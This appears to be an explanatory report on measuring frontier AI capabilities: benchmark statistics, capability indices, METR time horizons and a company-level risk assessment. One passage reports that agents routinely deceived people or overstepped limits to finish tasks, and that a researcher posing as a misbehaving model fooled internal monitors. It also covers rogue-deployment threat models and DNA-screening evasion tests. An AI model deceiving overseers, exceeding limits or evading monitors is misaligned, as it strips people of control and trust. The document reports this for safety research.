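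(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that succeeds about one time in seven would fail every attempt in roughly 5% of 20-attempt tests. Anyone who could retry it freely would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five attempts.

Extra attempts tighten this bound slowly. For a large number of attempts n, it is about 3/n, so evaluators need about 300 failures without a success to bring it down to 1%. If all six runs of a task in a METR round fail, the bound is still 39%. Because six runs reveal so little about any one task, the estimate has to come from the whole suite.

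Real attempts are often not independent either. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. The agent's results varied from run to run only on the remaining third. Repeating a task that a model always fails adds almost no information about other tasks. If evaluators made four attempts at each of five tasks, and all four attempts at a task always had the same result, they would in effect have five observations instead of 20, and the bound would rise from 14% to 45%.

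More attempts do not correct for weak elicitation, and an attacker may find better prompts or tools than the evaluators used.

### How long a result stays valid

Even a precise result goes out of date. Suppose ability, measured by the length of task a model can finish, doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Over a six-month gap between tests, it grows by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

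To stay below a threshold until the next test, a developer therefore needs its current model to score less than about a third of the threshold. If the threshold were 100-hour tasks, a result of 30 hours would be acceptable, but a result of 40 hours would require the developer to test again sooner or prepare its safeguards now.

Testing every three months would reduce the necessary margin to 1.8. But the margin has to cover the time from when evaluators receive one model to when they have a result for the next, so a two-week round stretches a six-month gap to six and a half months and raises the margin from 3.2 to 3.5. If progress sped up until ability doubled every three months, a six-month gap would need a margin of 4. Measurement error increases the margin further. If the model's true ability could be twice the estimate, the necessary margin would double from 3.2 to 6.4.

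The formula assumes smooth growth, but a company's best model improves in steps. The Forum observes that developers who increase capabilities in small, planned steps encounter fewer surprises. It also estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, while tests for particular bottlenecks can take up to a couple of weeks. A developer can therefore run the quick comparisons throughout training and keep the slower tests for models that have nearly used up the margin.

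### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. Each covers one model or a small group of models, and METR produced 12 in partnership with a developer. Many were timed to a launch, although the launch date is arbitrary for dangers that begin inside a company.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) proposed an alternative in which METR would periodically assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public account of the risk from the industry. The first such exercise, the Frontier Risk Report, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its capabilities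 were advancing. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report itself.

METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

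In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to assess agents' means. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

The evidence about motive came mainly from incidents METR collected from system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

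An agent's opportunity to misbehave depends on how well the company monitors it. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. The most advanced models lacked this privacy because they relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and monitors can read that reasoning.

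METR concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

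METR considers this design much more promising than release-time testing for assessing risks from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. With broader evidence and deeper access, METR could set an upper bound on its estimate of the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. The assessment could also weigh agents' capabilities against the safeguards around them, which a capability test leaves out. For misuse by the public, though, the most important time to test is still release, because a developer cannot learn from an assessment every several months whether the model it plans to launch next week would help someone make a biological weapon.

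The pilot also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of the four could have withdrawn without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving its own information for publication. METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected its choices. For example, it was slow to contest redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

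Redactions became a larger problem in the next company-level exercise, which looked at how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

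## Broad benchmark suites and capability indices

Before a release, a developer runs a suite of dozens of tests, because no single benchmark covers everything its thresholds describe. A suite produces too many scores to weigh together easily, so developers and outside groups also compute a capability index, a single number for a model's general ability, estimated statistically from its scores on many benchmarks. Evaluators rely mainly on individual tests for biological weapons and cyberattack. An index matters most for automated AI research, because several thresholds there concern the pace of progress and evaluators need a way to measure it.

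### What a suite contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, and groups their tests by the threshold each test informs. Biology has separate groups for the High and Critical levels. AI self-improvement has only a High group, and cyberattack has only a Critical group, presumably because OpenAI already treated earlier models as High. In all three areas, OpenAI also reports "informational" tests that belong to neither level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the conclusions that both models reached Critical for cyberattack and High for biological and chemical weapons, and that Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for self-improvement.

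The biology tests range from exam questions to tasks that resemble research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests for GPT-Rosalind-6, a life-science model. Four cover the biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting skills that a novice would lack. The other four concern the behaviour of proteins, viruses and plasmids, such as how well a coronavirus enters cells, and are closer to a specialist's work.

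Some of the informational tests are more experimental. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights one called Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the probability that it supports a given hypothesis. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, but 21 are too few to reveal anything except a large improvement. In another test, from Sequitur Research, the model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks of its own results.

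GPT-6.2 Astra performed barely better in biology than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports slightly lower scores on the High-level tests and slightly higher ones on the Critical-level tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment completed in 18 days, reports similarly mixed results. The newer model scored about three percentage points higher on a virology test and slightly higher on one about human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio excludes refused questions from these scores, so they measure the model's knowledge, which may far exceed what it provides to users.

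SecureBio's most important finding came from its separate tests of refusals. DNA-synthesis companies screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and one test asks an agent to get around that screening. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas GPT-6 Astra had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one.

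The cyber results changed far more. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 below Critical because it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built a test of almost exactly this ability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its designers had its security reviewed and deliberately planted no way in, so the model has to find its own. With safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

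| Test | What the model does | GPT-6.2 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answers hard questions about virology | About 61% | GPT-6 Astra about 58%, experts 21.6% |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilds published biological AI tools from the papers | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the tool | Some results beat the published ones |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Gets sequences past DNA-order screening | 69.8% | GPT-6 Astra 72.8% |
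| Zero Energy | Breaks into a hardened network | 12 of 12 | GPT-6 Astra 11, GPT-5.6 Sol 0 |

### Tests that no longer discriminate

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability. Only ExploitGym can still show further improvement.

Scores on Zero Energy rose from zero to nearly full marks between one model and the next. The benchmark therefore gave no early warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol's zero did not show whether the model was close to succeeding. It also cannot show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra. A test on which scores rise over several model generations is more useful for monitoring than a harder test on which they rise all at once.

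The virology test has a different limitation. Astra's score of 61% leaves room to rank models, but it is already almost three times the experts' score. A few more points would hardly change anyone's view of whether the model knows enough virology to help a novice. A test can therefore stop being useful for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold well before it saturates.

A benchmark can saturate below 100%. Questions can be ambiguous and graders inconsistent, so even a perfect model might score well below full marks. OpenAI thinks scores on its medical benchmark HealthBench are approaching such a "noise ceiling". After an adjustment for answer length, GPT-5 scored 57.7 on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than GPT-5, scoring 60.5 to its 46.2.

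Developers respond by replacing old tests with harder ones, which makes it difficult to compare scores over time. OpenAI also warns that many scores can't be compared across system cards because its datasets and graders have changed. A model's score also depends on how long it reasons, and in the GPT-5.6 card OpenAI began to show results as a curve across levels of effort. To track progress over several years, evaluators need a way to combine results from tests that few models have in common.

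### How many scores become one

The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a first version built on nearly 40 benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which adapts item response theory, the statistics behind many school and intelligence tests. Each model gets an ability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

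score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When the slope is steep, a small difference in ability changes the score a lot. Scores rise almost linearly with ability near the middle of the curve and flatten toward either end, which is how the formula represents saturation.

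To get from scores back to abilities, the formula has to run in reverse. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)), and they equal α(C − D). Suppose three models take an old test and a harder new one, with these invented results:

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | Not taken | −1 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | 95% | 88% | 3 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we define them by setting the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The models' abilities then equal the log-odds of their old scores, about −1, 1 and 3. On the new test, the log-odds are −2 for model B and 2 for model C. These two models are 2 units apart in ability but 4 apart in log-odds, so the new test's slope is 4/2 = 2. Its difficulty is halfway between their abilities, at 2.

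Model A never took the new test, but the formula predicts log-odds of 2 × (−1 − 2) = −6, or a score of about 0.2%. A later model that took only the new test and scored 95% would have an ability of 2 + 3/2 = 3.5. This model and model A have no test in common, but they can be compared on the same scale because models B and C took both tests.

The example also shows why a saturated test adds so little. If model C had scored 93% or 97% on the old test, its estimated ability from that test alone would be 2.6 or 3.5. The same two-point error would change the estimate by only 0.1 for model B on the old test, and by about 0.1 for model C on the new test, which is far from saturated.

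Five scores exactly determine the five unknowns in this example. Real data have many more scores, and these contain errors, so no set of values reproduces them all. Epoch AI's software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The scale is a convention, like degrees Celsius, so these numbers do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more able than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7.

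### The slope as an alarm

If AI begins to speed up AI research, general ability should start to rise faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the index to detect this. Evaluators plot the best score so far against release dates, fit one line before a suspected break and another after it, and compare the slopes. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rises 90% faster from April 2024 onward than before. The change came far too early to suggest automated research, but it roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

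The measured acceleration depends heavily on where the break in the trend is placed. In April 2026, Anthropic applied its own version of the index to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. If the threshold is a doubling of the growth rate, the first result is just below it and the second is more than double it. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, returned to the earlier trend.

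Still, the alarm served its purpose by prompting a search for the cause. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI. The index alone could not have shown this, because more computing power, a clever idea and automated research would all bend the line in the same way.

A slower, sustained change is harder to detect. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the index normally rises by 15.5 points a year, doubling that pace adds an extra 1.3 points a month. The extra progress would take more than three months to exceed the 4.4 points between Gemini 3 Pro's score and the top of its interval, and developers do not release a new best model every month.

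Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) handles the choice of break more carefully. It takes four measures of progress and fits eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fits each curve using only the early data, tests its predictions against the next six months, and then repeats the process with more of the data. Epoch AI also varies which models it counts, partly because a developer that releases more often can seem to progress faster.

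Three measures had clearly accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, with the reasoning models' line two to three times as steep. But several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. Two lines imply that progress sped up once, while the curves imply that it keeps getting faster. This difference matters for Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which requires a trend that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

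### Indices kept by companies and by METR

Epoch AI can score only models that it or others have tested, mostly released ones. A developer can add its unreleased models and private tests, which lets it see a change months earlier. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version combines Epoch AI's public data with its own and covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's index are not comparable with scores on Epoch AI's. This matters less for the slope, which compares Anthropic's models with one another. Mowshowitz reports that METR drew on this index to estimate a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025.

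OpenAI devotes a section of the GPT-6.2 card to its own variant, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index. Keeping tests private prevents other developers from training on them, but the company that writes them still can, even if only by choosing whichever training method raises its internal scores. Outsiders also can't check whether the suite still resembles the work they care about.

METR now has an index too, called MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, presents it alongside time horizons. The update covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research. An outside index like this is easier to compare across companies but, like Epoch AI's, leaves out unreleased models.

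### What the choice of tests does to the trend

An index summarises only the tests it includes. In Epoch AI's analysis, the three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI offers this as one explanation, but adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change in the trend. Developers may also have trained on some of the test questions, which would raise scores without raising ability.

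Some narrowness is acceptable when assessing automated AI research, which is largely programming and mathematics, but it is a bigger problem for other dangers. A single score for general ability would hide both the jump on Zero Energy and the near-standstill in biology, so an index can't replace separate tests for each threshold.

The data are also limited. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. By comparison, a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people. When Epoch AI adds a group of hard coding benchmarks, a model that is especially good at coding can rise above the trend partly because more of the tests now measure coding.

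### Whether "twice as fast" has a fixed meaning

Lewis's main objection is that AI ability has no interval scale, whichever tests are used. On an interval scale, such as temperature, a step of one unit always means the same amount. Saying that progress has doubled requires such a scale. Lewis argues that benchmarks show only which of two models is better.

In the invented scores above, the old test's score rises by 46 points from model A to B and by 22 from B to C, as if progress had halved. The new test's score rises by about 12 points and then by 76, as if progress had sped up sixfold. The index puts both steps at 2 units, but only because it assumes a logistic curve. The cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve, fits the same five scores perfectly once the new test's slope and difficulty are adjusted, and it makes the second step about 16% smaller than the first.

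More generally, one can stretch or squeeze the ability scale without changing any predicted score, as long as the models stay in the same order and the curve changes to compensate. The data can rule out these alternative scales only if one assumes that all benchmarks follow a curve of the same shape, and Lewis sees little reason to believe that they do.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice, because replacing ECI scores with ranks gives similar results. The larger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning appeared around 2024, just as reasoning models did. In the ECI, benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Lewis suspects that the new tests favored what the new models did well, which produced some of the apparent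 acceleration. METR's time horizon might share this flaw, because its short and long tasks come from different collections. If so, its agreement with the ECI is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The formula already allows for steeper slopes, so they are not an error in themselves. In the example, the 76-point jump on the new test counted for only 2 units. But the ECI's fitting procedure penalises extreme slopes, and Lewis finds that without this penalty the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as the older ones. If the penalty held the example's new test to a slope of 1.5 instead of 2, that test would put models B and C 2.7 units apart, and progress would appear to have sped up by a third. Lewis calls the evidence for this account of 2024 "far from conclusive". Epoch AI's explanation, that reasoning models really did improve faster, fits the same dates.

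A stricter statistical model doesn't solve the problem. If a model assumes that every benchmark has the same slope, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every test. This gives a true interval scale for answering test questions, but nobody knows how that scale relates to the ability to do research. Without any assumption about the curves, the scores provide only a ranking.

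According to Lewis, Epoch AI holds that the ECI is linear in ability, or at least in how impressive a model is, but may not be linear in other things people care about. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead fits the same kind of statistical model to individual tasks, then aligns their estimated difficulty with the time people need to complete them. A step on the scale can then stand for, say, a doubling of human working time.

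This gives the unit a meaning, but researchers must still choose whether ability corresponds to the time or to its logarithm. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis points out that if ability is proportional to time, that single update was a greater advance than everything before it. The unit is also hard to apply to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from ECI scores with the lengths that companies report from internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

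The best reply to Lewis does not require a true scale. Suppose g is any smooth, increasing function that converts the index score C into "real" ability. The pace of real progress is then g′(C), the slope of g at C, times the pace on the index. C is practically the same just before and just after a sudden break, so g′(C) cancels when we divide the pace after the break by the pace before it. If the pace suddenly doubles on the index, it therefore doubles on every other smooth scale too.

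That reply supports claims of acceleration based on a sharp break and a short comparison, but short comparisons are noisy, as Mythos Preview showed. Over longer periods, C rises a good deal and g′(C) may change with it. The comparison in Anthropic's threshold spans at least three model generations, which is long enough for the choice of scale to matter. The reply also assumes that the measurement has no kink at the break, but a sudden change in the mix of benchmarks could produce one.

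Evaluators could guard against such a kink by computing both slopes from the same set of tests. The tests would have to be easy enough for the older models to score above zero and hard enough that the newer ones don't saturate them. Epoch AI says the shortage of benchmarks with that much range is the main limit on its own analysis.

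## Measuring ability by the length of task an AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in a familiar unit, the working time of a human expert. A capability index has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain doesn't show what new tasks a model can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. Agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but struggled to string many together, which suggested that longer tasks should be harder for them. METR found that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

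### Timing people, running agents and fitting a curve

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person well under a minute and the longest about 30 hours. Each task contains written instructions, a place to enter the solution and a program that scores it (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). People and agents use the same setup.

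METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. Typically, about four people attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of a single slow worker. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded.

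Agents then attempt every task several times, and each run counts as a pass or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to finish the task, and p is the model's chance of success. The left side is the log-odds of success, measured in logits. The slope β is the number of logits the model loses each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂ t = α/β. Many tasks are variants of one another, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as four tasks.

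Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, so the 80% point lies 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below the 50% point:

16 hours / 2^2.31 ≈ 3.2 hours

The same curve predicts success on 65% of attempts at eight-hour tasks and 35% of attempts at 32-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be just under five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

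The 80% and 50% horizons are less independent than they look because, as METR (2026) points out, a curve with only two parameters cannot fit the top and the bottom of the data separately. Suppose the model in the example improves only on very long tasks. The fitted curve becomes flatter, perhaps with a slope of 0.5 and a 50% horizon of 18 hours. The 80% horizon then drops from 3.2 hours to 2.6, although the model has not become worse at anything.

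### What a 16-hour horizon means

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how difficult the task is for people, not how long the model can work alone, as many readers assume. The calculation does not include the agent's running time. An agent can run for days and achieve nothing. When agents succeed, METR says, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things.

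Short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

GPT-5's all-or-nothing results were typical. Even on a task at its 50% horizon, a model often passes every run or fails every run. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% are. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) finds no clear sign that this happens because runs launched together share some chance feature of the test environment. The rate at which both runs in a pair succeed differs by −0.04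 between pairs from the same batch and pairs from different batches, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09. More probably, the time a task takes humans leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

METR bases a task's length on the time its contractors need, and they know nothing about the task beyond its instructions. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time.

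### From seven months to less than four

METR's first plot of horizons against release dates showed that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

In January 2026 METR released an enlarged suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software written by the UK AI Security Institute, but the switch made little difference to the results.

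| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Enlarged | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Enlarged | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time depends more on the trend's starting date than on the task suite. On the original suite, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by almost half, whereas enlarging the suite shortens it by about a fifth. A doubling time of four months fits the enlarged suite and models since 2023, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes that figure to the original chart.

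The enlarged suite made the trend steeper, lowering the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It prefers the new suite but concedes that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so any agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate studies would be.

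Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, while the estimate rose from 289 minutes to 320. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less.

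In its report for December to February, METR called the enlarged suite already nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low.

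In May METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. A model this strong passes most of the tasks at almost every length, so the point where its curve drops to 50% depends on a handful of long tasks, most of which nobody has timed, and on the curve's shape, which the formula imposes. The ends of the interval are 2.7 doublings apart. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that is nearly ten months of progress, so the measurement could not show whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend or behind it.

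### The second suite

METR published results from a second suite on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the first, and more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgment. On this suite, the best models' horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, between the enlarged suite's rates since 2023 and since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

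A working week is roughly 40 hours. At the new rate, a horizon grows from 16 hours to 40 in less than five months, so the result is consistent with the May measurement for Mythos Preview. But the two figures come from different tasks, and the earlier one was very uncertain.

Most of the human times in the second suite are estimates. Estimates were already common in January, when METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. Having four people attempt one 40-hour task would take up to 160 hours of skilled work for a single data point, and those who failed would supply no completion time. Kinniment and colleagues mention the difficulty in their paper's title, which describes models' abilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

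Beyond a few weeks, task length may no longer be a very useful measure of ability. Cotra observes that an hour's debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, whereas a team can divide a month's work and nearly always should divide a year's. Many large projects may be little more than collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing the others. A two-week horizon would then not rule out that a model could do the work of a research department.

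Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a large project rely on a shared sense of the whole that written plans do not capture, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough for agents that lack this sense might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would not grow just because a task has many separable parts.

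### Errors in the human times

METR's original calculation treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler, the pseudonym of a writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out what happens without that assumption. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable:

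| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Take account of failed human attempts | Estimates 28% to 47% higher |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Estimates 2.3 times higher or lower |

METR averages only the times of successful attempts. If two people finish a hard task in six hours and two others give up after ten, METR records the task's length as six hours, although a typical expert would probably need longer.

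A little algebra shows why the doubling time survives. Suppose every human time is wrong by the same factor k. Each horizon h then becomes kh, and on the logarithmic scale of METR's chart,

log₂(kh) = log₂ k + log₂ h

Every point moves up or down by the same distance, and the slope of the line, which gives the doubling time, does not change.

An error in task times that grows with the length of the task would change the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks shorter than a typical expert's. If a typical expert's time rose by a factor of 2.2 whenever the recorded time doubled, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3.2 months. Estimated times could introduce a similar error in either direction, because METR relies on them mainly for long tasks. The finding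 that the doubling time is robust is therefore less certain for the second suite, where most task times are estimates.

If a developer sets its threshold at a fixed task length, a 2.3-fold measurement error would make it declare the threshold crossed more than four months too early or too late. The same error would affect a threshold based on the pace of progress much less.

### Whether each doubling is the same size

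METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, and required only that longer tasks never become easier on average. They fitted the spline to some families of tasks and checked its predictions on the others. It did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

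Difficulty turned out to rise almost linearly over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability there produces a large gain in horizon. To use invented numbers, if difficulty normally rose by one unit per doubling of human time but by only 0.2 in the flat region, an improvement of 0.8 units would multiply a horizon by 16 in the flat region and by 1.7 elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold steps on METR's chart.

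The correction mostly affects models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which are years behind the frontier. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, though some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Their statistical model also gives each AI model an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into time. After rescaling, these scores are very close to METR's original horizons, closer than the corrected horizons are. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

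For current models, the more pressing uncertainty concerns tasks longer than 30 hours, the limit of this analysis. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising with task length along the same line. If difficulty levelled off again between one week and one month, horizons would rise sharply with little real progress, and if it rose more steeply, they would seem to stall. A straight-line fit would not reveal either case. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of diagnostics for the second suite, which is the right place to look for such a bend.

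Even accurate measurements of the past trend don't determine how it will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the results from the enlarged suite. The curves fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts diverge sharply. The same analysis argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, a far larger error than anyone has found in the 50% horizons.

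### Clean tasks and messy work

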